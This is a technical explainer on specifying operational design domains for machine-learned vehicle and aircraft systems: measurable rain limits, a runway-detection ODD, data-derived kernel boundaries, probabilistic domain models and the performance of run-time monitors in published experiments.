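Engineers can choose the attributes of an operational design domain by working backwards from a hazard, so that each attribute has a reason to be included. For example, a car might fail to stop before a stationary lorry. Its stopping distance depends directly on its speed, and also on how hard it can brake, which the road surface, gradient and tyres affect. Fog, rain and light affect whether the car detects the lorry in time.

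The method is weaker for learned models because people have trouble predicting these models' mistakes, as Li and colleagues found. An engineer may therefore leave out an attribute, such as low sun behind a road sign, until the model fails a test because of it. ISO expects developers to keep widening or narrowing the ODD as they learn more. ASAM also wants safety engineers to be able to generate a catalogue of situations from a written ODD and search it for hazards they missed.

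Engineers must also choose how much detail to give. Under ISO's rules, an ODD that includes a broad attribute includes everything beneath it, so one that permits "rain" permits a cloudburst. Likewise, an ODD that includes a zone on a map includes everything inside it unless the developer explicitly excludes it. For example, a boundary around a city is easy to enforce, but it also includes the city's flood-prone underpasses unless they are excluded.

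### Turning "no heavy rain" into a measurable entry

ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute. The table shows one entry in successive versions. The 2.5 millimetres an hour, two minutes and 40 kilometres an hour come from ISO's examples.

| Version | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| No heavy rain | What counts as heavy, and who decides |
| Rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour | Where to measure it, and over how long |
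| The same, as a one-minute average at the vehicle | Whether a brief shower must end the trip |
| The same, but with up to two minutes of heavier rain | How heavy that rain may be, and how soon more may follow |
| The same, with a top speed of 40 km/h in any rain | How much water is on the road |

The averaging time makes a large difference. If 2 millimetres of rain fall in five minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly average is 2 millimetres an hour, within the limit, but the rate during those five minutes is 24 millimetres an hour. A one-minute average would show the burst, but some gauges can't provide one. A common type collects water in a small bucket that tips after every 0.2 millimetres of rain. At 2.5 millimetres an hour it tips once every 4.8 minutes, so the car would need a faster instrument.

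A rain limit may depend on drop size as well as rate. In an example from ASAM's early concept for OpenODD, rain is heavy when it falls at more than 5 millimetres an hour and the drops are more than 1 millimetre across. Rain at 6 millimetres an hour in drops of 0.9 millimetres is therefore not heavy. A real shower contains drops of many sizes, and the example does not specify whether to use the average or the largest. Rain at 4 millimetres an hour is neither light in ISO's example nor heavy in ASAM's, so "light rain only" and "no heavy rain" would be different limits.

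The two-minute allowance is sensible, because a car should not have to abandon a trip for every passing shower. But without a minimum gap, two minutes of heavy rain could follow ten seconds after the last two. A fuller entry might read:

> The one-minute average rainfall at the vehicle is at most 2.5 mm per hour. For up to two minutes in any 30, it may rise to 10 mm per hour. The vehicle travels at no more than 40 km/h in any rain. A missing reading counts as outside the ODD.

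The developer would have to justify each of these numbers with tests. Even a stricter rain limit would not cover floods, because an underpass may stay full for hours after the rain rate falls to zero. The ODD therefore needs a separate entry for standing water, with its own way of measuring depth.

### The ODD of a vision-based landing system

Dario and colleagues give a complete ODD for a system that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera, so that the aircraft can work out its own position. Six of its quantities have numerical ranges:

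| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll (tilt to one side) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | −10° to 10° |

The runway must also have distinctive markings, such as a centreline, and be fully visible in the image. The aircraft's position must be within the ranges for only one runway. The landing must take place in clear daylight, without fog, rain or other bad weather.

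The path angles make the permitted space a cone. Three nautical miles from the point where it aims to land, the aircraft can be between about 210 and 370 metres above that point and up to about 390 metres to either side. At half the distance, these limits are half as large. Using angles avoids the separate rule for every distance that limits in metres would have needed.

Because the ODD requires a single runway, an aircraft approaching parallel runways may not enter it until late in the approach. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways, side by side and 300 metres apart, and an aircraft flies straight towards one of them. From three nautical miles away, the other is only about 3 degrees to the side, so both qualify and the aircraft is outside the ODD. It enters the ODD about 2.3 nautical miles out, where the angle to the other runway passes 4 degrees.

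Some of these entries are more precise than others. An aircraft can check the six ranges with satellite positioning and motion sensors. "Clear daylight" specifies neither a visibility in metres nor a height of the sun, so it has the same weakness as "no heavy rain".

The researchers checked the ODD against LARD, a public collection of runway images. Its training set has 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio, of which 7,868, or 64 per cent, fell within the six ranges. The check could not cover weather because the images have no record of it. Treating the whole set as matching the ODD would overestimate the relevant training data by more than half.

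Dario and colleagues removed the other 4,344 images, in line with advice from safety authorities that training data should represent the ODD. Keeping some of them could be useful, because an aircraft that drifts out of the cone still needs a sensible output while the fallback begins, and a model trained only on images from inside the boundary may be least reliable outside it. But developers who keep such images should exclude them when estimating how well the model works inside the ODD.

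The researchers used 6,410 of the remaining images, showing 22 runways, for training and the other 1,458, showing five different runways, for validation. They kept the runways separate because images of the same one are so alike that a model could score well on a runway just because it was in the training set.

The training images can all fall within the ranges and still miss many combinations of values. Dividing each of the six ranges into five equal steps gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Even if no two training images shared a combination, they would cover no more than 41 per cent of the total.

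An ODD is also hard to specify because it can describe either the system or the model's input. Roll and distance describe the aircraft, while brightness and contrast describe the image. An aircraft can be perfectly placed while a smeared lens spoils the image. Dario and colleagues also point out that developers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions. Developers can set exact limits on the aircraft's position, but nobody has a comparable list of measurements for everything that makes an image look like a runway.

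### Why separate ranges miss dangerous combinations

A taxonomy is an ordered list of parameters, and an ODD gives each of them a range. An ontology also records how the parameters depend on each other, for example that rain reduces tyre grip and so lengthens the stopping distance. Usage varies, and ASAM sometimes treats the two words as near-synonyms.

An ODD might allow speeds of up to 25 metres per second, visibility of at least 60 metres, and road surfaces on which the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared or more. Each limit is reasonable alone, but at top speed on the wettest permitted road, the car needs about 91 metres to stop, compared with 57 in the dry. It can therefore be within all three limits and still be unable to stop in time for an obstacle it first sees 60 metres away.

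An ontology would include the missing relation, that the stopping distance must not exceed the visibility *s*:

*vt + v²/(2a) ≤ s*

For a delay *t* of half a second, a deceleration *a* of 4 metres per second squared and a visibility of 60 metres, the highest safe speed *v* is 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour.

ISO requires developers to define such dependencies in a prescribed format, and gives the example of a car that may drive at 70 kilometres an hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. Finding them all is difficult because thirty attributes form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, far more than engineers can study one at a time. Engineers can derive some of the relations from physics, as they do for braking. But physics is little help in predicting how glare, a wet road and worn lane markings together affect a learned model, so developers have to look for those relations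 in test results or derive the boundary from recorded data.

### Micro-ODDs

Developers could avoid the dangerous corner by lowering the speed limit to 20 metres per second everywhere, but the car would then be needlessly slow on dry roads. They can instead divide the ODD into micro-ODDs, each with its own, narrower ranges. The safety researcher Philip Koopman and two colleagues proposed this idea in 2019, in work on safe following distances. ASAM similarly expects engineers to want to divide an ODD into areas that need different capabilities.

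The car in the example could have two:

- *Dry:* deceleration of at least 7 metres per second squared, visibility of at least 60 metres, speed of up to 25 metres per second.
- *Wet:* deceleration of at least 4 metres per second squared, visibility of at least 60 metres, speed of up to 20 metres per second.

Even the worst combination of conditions within each micro-ODD is now safe, because the car needs 57 metres to stop in the dry and 60 in the wet. Engineers can again check each range separately, provided that the car can identify which micro-ODD it is in.

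Much of the risk lies in that proviso. A car travelling at 25 metres per second has to slow to 20 when it meets rain. At a gentle 2 metres per second squared, this takes 2.5 seconds and about 56 metres. During that time, the car has left the dry micro-ODD but is still too fast for the wet one. It must therefore either slow down before the road gets wet or keep a larger margin in the dry.

Subdividing an ODD also leaves less evidence for each part. Three levels of rain, three of light and four types of road make 36 micro-ODDs. If each needs 300 million failure-free miles, the total is 10.8 billion. Micro-ODDs are therefore most useful where a calculation, such as the one for braking, can replace much of the testing.

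### Conditions that nobody listed

No list of attributes is complete, so an ODD needs a rule for whatever it does not mention. ASAM calls an ODD permissive if it includes unmentioned conditions from the underlying ontology and restrictive if it excludes them. Omissions from a permissive ODD can be dangerous. In ASAM's example, a permissive ODD that fails to mention lane width includes lanes 1.5 metres wide, which are too narrow for an ordinary car.

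The restrictive rule is the better default when errors can cause serious harm, because a forgotten entry then reduces availability. But it protects only against omissions from the ODD, not from the ontology. Suppose the ODD permits dry motorways in daylight, and the ontology has no entry for smoke. A dry motorway under smoke from a daytime grass fire meets every condition, and the software has no attribute for excluding it. ASAM accepts that an ontology can never be exhaustive and asks only that an ODD be complete relative to the ontology it uses. Run-time monitors have to detect conditions missing from the ontology, and they can miss some too.

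ASAM also wants a binary boundary, with every situation either inside or outside, but measurements are rarely that clear. If a gauge reads 2.4 millimetres an hour with an error of up to 0.3, the true rate may be on either side of a limit of 2.5. The developer has to decide in advance that doubtful readings count as outside, because otherwise the software will in effect treat them as inside.

### Defining the exit and tracing ranges to tests

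ISO allows a vehicle that is about to leave its ODD to hand over to a user, move to a minimal risk condition, or switch to a degraded mode, such as driving more slowly. The system should predict the exit early enough for the chosen option to work. This is easy when the boundary is on a map and the route is known. It is much harder when a car leaves a long, dry tunnel and meets a cloudburst within a second. The car's rain gauge gives no warning, so the developer must either use another source, such as weather radar or reports from cars ahead, or exclude such tunnels from the ODD when storms are likely.

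The standard leaves the details of monitoring and the basic test procedures to others. It does say what the tests should cover: correct operation inside the ODD, behaviour as the vehicle crosses the boundary, and its response outside. For the rain entry, engineers could:

- drive in steady rain of 2 millimetres an hour;
- raise the rate from 2 to 12 millimetres an hour during a trip and check that the fallback works;
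- try to start a trip in rain of 12 millimetres an hour, which the car should refuse;
- disconnect the gauge and check that the car treats the missing reading as an exit.

If each range is linked to its tests, a developer who wants to raise the rain limit to 4 millimetres an hour can see which results would no longer cover the whole range. ASAM wants software that can compare two versions of an ODD and list the scenarios that the change adds or removes. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that software can detect when the data in use have moved away from the ODD and the training data, but that retraining the model may then require revising the ODD, a process they describe as slow and costly.

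### Where regulators approve or restrict an ODD

A developer usually drafts the ODD, but others can decide whether it is acceptable. ISO gives the example of a city council that writes one as part of a contract for a driverless service. The council's version describes what it wants to buy, and the manufacturer's describes what the vehicle can do, so someone has to compare the two before deployment.

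National authorities approve vehicles under rules that increasingly refer to ODDs. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must support their safety case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Draft guidance on applying the regulation discusses ODDs (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

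The rules do not yet settle how to describe an operational design domain (ODD). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, a summary of the UN working group's plans, lists a taxonomy for describing ODDs among the subjects that the original versions did not address. Two manufacturers can therefore describe similar ODDs in different terms, and an authority has to work out whether "moderate rain" in one means the same as "light rain" in the other.

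Regulators can also narrow the permitted conditions after a service has started, as California did with Waymo in 2026.

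## Deriving the boundary from recorded data

Engineers can usually give a sensible range for each condition in an ODD, but they often cannot say which combinations of conditions a learned model handles. Some researchers therefore collect records of the conditions in which a system has operated and calculate a boundary around them instead.

### Human and machine descriptions of a domain

In their 2024 SAFECOMP position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that the problem is more fundamental than missing combinations. People describe a domain in terms of roads, weather and traffic, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, so its real domain is a set of such arrays. The paper includes a photograph of street art that an object detector labelled as a bus. It also cites the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona,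 in which a test car's software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, even though pedestrians and bicycles are both ordinary entries in an ODD.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that engineers who trust the human description of a model's domain may test fog and rain thoroughly and still miss the inputs the model gets wrong. Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained model to map the domain it actually handles, then choosing safeguards for the gaps. They are unsure whether this is feasible. Someone would have to translate the model's internal representation into terms safety engineers can use, and each retraining might move the boundary.

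However, inspectors have to understand a limit before they can certify it. EASA's guidance asks developers to define the parameters of the ODD and trace them to the operating conditions of the whole aircraft. The latest draft, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the person using the system may be elsewhere or absent.

Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, turns a plain-language description into scenarios and links each scenario to the recordings that represent it. A regulator could then trace a requirement to its data, or a recording back to its requirement. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, also derive the ODD of a learned component from documents that people write first, such as a concept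 of operations. Regulators need readable limits like these even if Ryan and McDermid are right, but a readable limit is not evidence that the model works inside it.

### A boundary made of kernels

The simplest boundary around a set of recorded points is the convex hull, which has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. If the records fall into two clusters, the hull also includes the space between them, where there is no data.

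Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, avoid this by placing a kernel on each recorded condition. A kernel is a function that equals 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a single parameter *x*, the kernel on record *i* is

*αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²))*

where *σᵢ* sets its width. The researchers, who work at the German Aerospace Center, combine all *N* kernels into one score, the affinity:

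*α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))*

A condition *x* is inside the ODD if its score *α(x)* reaches a threshold. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a condition near several records scores higher than one near a single record.

The widths come from the spacing of the data. Let *dᵢ* be the distance from record *i* to its nearest neighbour and *m* the median of those distances. Apart from a tiny minimum that keeps the width above zero,

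*σᵢ² = m² × ln(N) × exp(−dᵢ/m)*

Records with close neighbours get wide kernels that cover the gaps between them, and isolated records get narrow ones. When there are several parameters, the researchers first put them on a common scale, then give each kernel its own width along each parameter.

Suppose a car has records at rainfall rates of 1, 2 and 6 millimetres an hour. The nearest-neighbour distances are 1, 1 and 4, so the median is 1. The formula gives widths of 0.64 for the kernels at 1 and 2, and 0.14 for the one at 6. At 1.5 millimetres an hour, the kernels at 1 and 2 each have a value of 0.73, so the affinity is 1 − 0.27², or 0.93. With a threshold of 0.5, the ODD consists of two intervals, from 0.24 to 2.76 and from 5.83 to 6.17. The convex hull would be the whole range from 1 to 6.

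The method excludes rain of 4 millimetres an hour because it contains no assumption that heavier rain is harder for the car. An engineer would expect a car that copes with 6 millimetres an hour to cope with 4 as well.

### Adding known bad points

Developers may also know of conditions that must stay outside the boundary, for instance because the system failed there. They set a maximum affinity, below the threshold, for these points. The algorithm finds the point that exceeds the maximum by the most, takes the kernel that contributes most to that point's affinity, and multiplies the kernel's *σ²* by a fixed factor below 1. It repeats this until none of these points exceeds the maximum. Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always ends.

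In the rain example, suppose the car failed at 3 millimetres an hour, the maximum affinity is 0.05 and the factor is one half. The score at 3 is 0.30, mostly from the kernel at 2. Halving that kernel's *σ²* once lowers the score to 0.09, and halving it again lowers it to 0.01.

| Rainfall (mm per hour) | Affinity before | Affinity after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
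| 6.1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The failure at 3 has also moved the upper end of the first interval from 2.76 to 2.40, which puts 2.5 outside the ODD. In tests on artificial regions, such corrections excluded at most 5 per cent of the good points that the boundary had previously accepted.

### Setting the threshold from held-out records

The threshold of 0.5 was arbitrary. Christensen and colleagues found that it wrongly accepted 86 per cent of the points outside an artificial region with five parameters and 1,000 records. With many parameters, the tails of distant kernels add up, so the useful thresholds lie very close to 1.

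The researchers therefore use split-conformal calibration. They set aside some of the good records at random before building any kernels, and choose the share *ε* of good conditions that the boundary may wrongly exclude. With *n* held-out records, the threshold is the *k*th lowest affinity among them, where *k* is *ε*(*n* + 1) rounded down.

With 99 held-out records and an *ε* of 10 per cent, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If the next good condition comes from the same source as the held-out records, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest ten places, so the chance of a false exclusion is at most 10 per cent, however the scores are distributed. For an *ε* of 1 per cent, a developer needs at least 99 held-out records, because *k* would be zero with fewer.

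In tests on artificial regions, a target of 10 per cent produced false-exclusion rates between 9.8 and 10.4 per cent. But false exclusions mainly reduce availability. Calibration does not bound the rate of the more dangerous error, accepting a condition that should be outside the boundary.

The guarantee also depends on future conditions coming from the same source as the held-out ones. Successive records from one flight are very similar, so a random split puts near-copies of the held-out records among the kernels. Records from later flights may match the kernels less closely, and the boundary would then exclude more of them than planned. Holding out whole flights would be a fairer test.

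### The collision-avoidance tests

Christensen and colleagues tried the method on two experimental systems that use neural networks to keep aircraft apart. The vertical system advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the horizontal system advises a turn. A state in the vertical system consists of the height difference between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. The horizontal system has seven parameters, including the distance and bearing of the other aircraft.

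The researchers built the boundaries from 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. They compared each boundary with a known ODD from earlier research, which consists of a range for each parameter. They drew a million test points for each system, half spread evenly over the known ODD and a margin around it, and half close to recorded states.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
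|---|---|---|
| Share of test points inside the known ODD | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Precision: share of accepted points inside the known ODD | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Recall at the calibrated threshold: share of points inside the known ODD that the method accepted | 0.592 | 0.461 |

The known ODD has no rules about combinations of variables, so an accepted point is wrong only if it lies outside the range for at least one variable. High precision therefore means that the kernels barely extend past the ends of those ranges. It is not evidence that the method can find a complicated boundary, which was the reason for using data.

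Recall is low because large parts of the known ODD contain no recorded states. Even lowering the threshold almost to zero raises the recall of the vertical boundary only to 0.633. The calibration also applies only to points from the same source as the held-out records. The threshold allowed for 10 per cent false exclusions, but the method rejected 41 per cent of the vertical test points inside the known ODD because they came from a different source.

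A separate test on the vertical system is closer to the real problem. The researchers removed every state in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in height and at most 8 seconds from their closest point. They built boundaries from 20,000 of the remaining states and tested them on held-out points from the removed region. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of these points and the kernels 4.2 per cent. After the researchers supplied the region's records as bad points, the kernels wrongly accepted 0.55 per cent.

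That last result required 62,192 bad points from a single region, and few developers have so many records of failure. The method also guarantees only that it excludes the bad points themselves. An expert could have excluded the whole region with a one-line rule about height and time. Christensen and colleagues agree that bad points should complement such rules, not replace them.

The kernel method is also no more accurate than older statistical methods. A Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a few overlapping bell curves, ranked points slightly better on all five artificial regions in the comparison. But the kernel method has advantages for certification, because the same records always produce the same boundary, regardless of their order, and developers can check that each known bad point is outside it.

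### Dense data are not evidence of safety

Christensen and colleagues themselves raise the central objection, which is that the boundary follows where data are dense, not necessarily where operation is safe. Drivers often follow the car ahead too closely, so recordings of ordinary motorway traffic contain many following distances that are too short for an emergency stop. A boundary built from those recordings would include those distances. It would also exclude a safe, empty road that nobody had recorded.

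Even if developers keep only the records in which the system performed well, the number of those records matters. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 independent passes through a condition without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000, while a single pass shows almost nothing. The kernel method merges repeated records before it builds the boundary, because duplicates would distort the kernel widths, so one pass and 30,000 passes through exactly the same condition produce the same kernel. The software stores the counts separately, and a safety argument would have to use them.

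The method does not resolve Ryan and McDermid's complaint either, because people still choose the parameters and the calculation never uses the neural network's answers. If the network's advice is bad in a state where the recorded data are dense, that state stays inside the boundary unless somebody labels it as bad. Applying kernels directly to images would avoid parameters chosen by people, but even a tiny image has hundreds of pixels, and five parameters were already enough to cause problems.

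Drawing a boundary around data can also make one of the checks regulators rely on ineffective. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes the usual order, in which developers define and validate an ODD and then sample data from it. EASA expects them to demonstrate that the test data cover the whole ODD. If they draw the ODD around the same data, the data will cover it almost automatically, and the check is unlikely to find a gap.

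In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues follow the usual order, starting from written ranges for a vertical collision-avoidance system. They divide each range into bins and require at least one tested state in every combination of bins that matters. Physics rules out many combinations. For example, an aircraft climbing at 3,200 feet a minute gains about 270 feet in five seconds, so it cannot hit a level aircraft 1,000 feet above it in that time. Removing impossible or harmless combinations cut the number to test by roughly 60 per cent, and the method then lists those that remain untested. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that faults may remain even in tested combinations, because the system may answer correctly for one state and incorrectly for another in the same combination.

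A kernel boundary is therefore most useful alongside a written ODD. If the two differ on a condition, either the records have a gap or the written ranges include something that never occurs. Christensen and colleagues suggest that experts use these differences to focus their review.

### Missing parameters and unequal frequencies

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) made an earlier attempt to describe ODDs through data in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. They sorted the data a model may receive into categories but did not calculate a boundary. One category, novelty data, covers cases like the smoke on a dry motorway, which are inside the ODD only because its designers left out a parameter.

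Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off model whose ODD limits only altitude and Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. The speed of sound rises with air temperature, which is not an ODD parameter. On an unusually warm day, altitude and Mach number can therefore match the training data even though the model's answer is wrong. A kernel boundary built on the same two parameters would still give this state a high affinity. Kaakai and colleagues point out that monitors may be unable to detect such novelty data during operation, because designers who knew what to measure would already have made it a parameter.

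The boundaries described so far also ignore how often each condition occurs. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) starts with an ODD that experts have written as an ontology. The ontology divides all situations into classes, and Wiesbrock assigns each class a probability.

Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7 per cent. Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting the separate results for cats and dogs by their true proportions.

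A railway or a road has too many combinations of weather, track and traffic for anyone to fill in a separate probability for each. Experts instead give the overall frequency of each attribute and a simple function for each dependency, such as lower temperatures in winter, and an algorithm calculates the rest. A customer or an auditor can read the result, unlike a set of kernels, and check its frequencies against real statistics.

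The probabilities also help to determine how many tests are enough. For a failure rate of about *p*, the number of randomly drawn tests needed to estimate it to within *d* is

*n ≥ (z/d)² × p*

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. A developer who expects one failure in 1,000 tests and wants to know the rate to within 0.05 percentage points needs about 15,400 tests.

People still define the classes in these models, so Ryan and McDermid's objection applies here too. Wiesbrock would keep dividing a class until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere inside it, but concedes that developers can hardly do this systematically. Drawing tests in proportion to frequency also leaves rare conditions barely tested, since 15,400 tests would include a one-in-10,000 condition only once or twice.

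An average can also hide a failure that affects only one group of people. In Wiesbrock's railway example, a system misses people with light skin on the tracks once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which meets the target even though the rate for people with dark skin does not. Wiesbrock proposes holding the group constant, drawing all other attributes according to their probabilities, and requiring the system to meet the target for each group separately.

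## How a system detects that it has left its limits

A limit on conditions takes effect only if something detects that the conditions have changed. Dario and colleagues, who wrote the ODD for the runway-finding system, sort run-time monitors into three types by what they check.

An *ODD monitor* compares measured conditions with the stated ranges. For example, it can read an aircraft's position from satellite navigation and reject any image taken outside the permitted cone. Its rules are short and explicit, so inspectors can verify them. It misses any problem its sensors do not measure, such as a smeared lens, and any error the model makes while conditions are within the ranges.

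An *out-of-distribution monitor* checks whether an input resembles the training data, for instance by comparing an image's brightness with that of the training images. It may detect the smeared lens even if the ODD doesn't list smears. It misses errors on ordinary-looking inputs and strange inputs whose measured properties are normal.

An *out-of-model-scope monitor* looks for signs that a particular model is wrong. A model's scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly, so two models trained on the same data can have different scopes. The signs might be a low confidence score, unusual internal values, or a runway that the model detects in one video frame but not the next. The monitor misses errors when the model's outputs and internal values resemble those it produces when it is correct.

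Researchers often call detectors that read a model's internal values "out-of-distribution". Dario and colleagues class them as out-of-model-scope monitors, because a strange internal value can come from either a strange input or a model that has misread an ordinary one.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, introduced the term "out-of-model-scope" and showed why it matters to distinguish it from "out-of-distribution". They tested a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes on increasingly bright versions of the photographs. It correctly classified 93.7 per cent of the originals, 80.4 per cent at a brightness factor of 2 and 37.9 per cent at a factor of 4.

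The network recognised one washed-out cat even at a factor of 4, but misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images would have discarded the right answer about the cat and accepted the wrong one about the frog. The threshold for "unfamiliar" is also unclear. At a factor of 2, the images are visibly different, but the network gets four out of five right.

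Guérin and colleagues then asked how much a perfect out-of-distribution monitor would help. They had assembled the test images and knew which were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a monitor that rejected exactly those. They ran it on two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. The easiest sets for the monitor showed objects from classes the network had never learned, so every answer was wrong and every rejection correct. Even on those sets, the monitor typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered photographs or attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

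One network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on, and a monitor that treats all training images as safe will miss those errors. Leaving such images out when building a simple monitor raised the share of errors it caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no extra false alarms. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the standard that follows from this work, which is that a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, however familiar the input.

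### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested a simple monitor of each type on the same task. A small object detector, YOLOv5-n, drew a box around the runway in each of 2,212 synthetic images, which showed 79 runways it had not seen in training. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the total area the two boxes covered. An image with a missing or extra box counted as an error.

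The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation against the six ranges in the ODD, but did not check the weather. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, quantity of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training set. For the out-of-model-scope monitor, the researchers collected the detector's internal values for correct detections in training, sorted them into groups and recorded the range of each group. The monitor rejected detections whose values fell outside all of these ranges.

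The researchers measured three shares of all images: *safety gain* (the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects its output), *residual hazard* (wrong but accepted), and *availability cost* (right but rejected).

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
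| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught almost half the errors. Their separate safety gains add up to 12.7 per cent, not far above their combined gain of 9.7 per cent, so they mostly caught different errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types of monitor complement each other.

But the monitors also rejected 40.8 per cent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have cut the residual hazard to 12.0 per cent. The detector was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20.2 per cent without monitors. The out-of-model-scope monitor was the most selective, since the detector was wrong on 38 per cent of the images it rejected. The figures for the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors were 22 and 21 per cent, barely better than chance.

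This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the system within conditions where the developer has evidence of how it performs, not to find errors. The detector was right on many images from outside the landing cone, but its developers had trained and validated it only on images from inside it.

### Damaged images

In a second test, the researchers damaged the images in five ways, each at three strengths. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage and they tested only the other two. These are some of the results for the out-of-distribution monitor alone:

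| Damage | Detector wrong | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% |
| Frosted blur, strong | 40.7% | 12.4% | 43.3% |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% |
| Noise, mild | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% |
| Noise, strong | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% |

Under the strongest noise, the detector failed on 81.6 per cent of images, and the monitor caught every failure by rejecting every image. The monitor showed no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but rejecting everything is reasonable at that failure rate. Under mild noise, it still rejected nearly every image, although the detector was right about two-thirds of the time. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such image damage is rare in practice.

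In strong fog, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected about 95 per cent of images. These rejections were correct even where the detector had found the runway, because the system's ODD excludes fog. The ODD monitor could not have detected the fog without weather data.

Medium frosted blur was the most dangerous case, because 32.7 per cent of all images produced errors that the monitor missed. The monitor rejected 19.4 per cent of the blurred images and 19.1 per cent of the undamaged ones, so it hardly responded to the blur. The blur nearly doubled the detector's errors but had little effect on the four properties that the monitor measured. Stronger blur did change them, and the monitor missed far fewer errors. Testing only with severe damage can therefore make a monitor look much safer than it is.

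Adding the out-of-model-scope monitor reduced undetected errors under medium blur only to 27.5 per cent. Under the strongest noise, the monitor alone caught about one error in 17. It relies on the internal values of the detector, which the noise has disrupted, so there is good reason to filter out clearly abnormal images first.

### When the monitors are worth their cost

A developer can make most monitors stricter by moving a threshold, which lowers the residual hazard and raises the availability cost. Christensen and colleagues' calibration fixes the share of good conditions that the monitor rejects, but somebody still has to choose that share.

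The penalties that Kalai and Kanade use can help with this decision. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *α*, the average cost per undamaged runway image is:

- 0.202 with no monitor;
- 0.105 + 0.408*α* with all three monitors;
- *α* if the system rejects everything, which amounts to not using the detector.

The three monitors do the least harm of these options only when *α* is between about 0.18 and 0.24, meaning an error is 4.2 to 5.6 times as harmful as a rejection. If errors are less harmful than that, the detector should run without monitors. If they are more harmful, as they surely are in a landing, it is better not to use the detector. Dario and colleagues likewise conclude that their monitors leave the detector available too rarely for safety-critical use.

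The monitors were simple examples chosen to illustrate the three types, and more capable ones would perform better. An aircraft takes many images during an approach, so losing one matters little, and comparing successive images can expose some errors. But a smear on the lens affects every image, so errors in successive images are far from independent.

### How well detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs

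Out-of-distribution detectors that learn only from familiar inputs have mathematical limits. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that no such method works in general, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and a detector can't determine from the examples alone whether an input in a gap is familiar.

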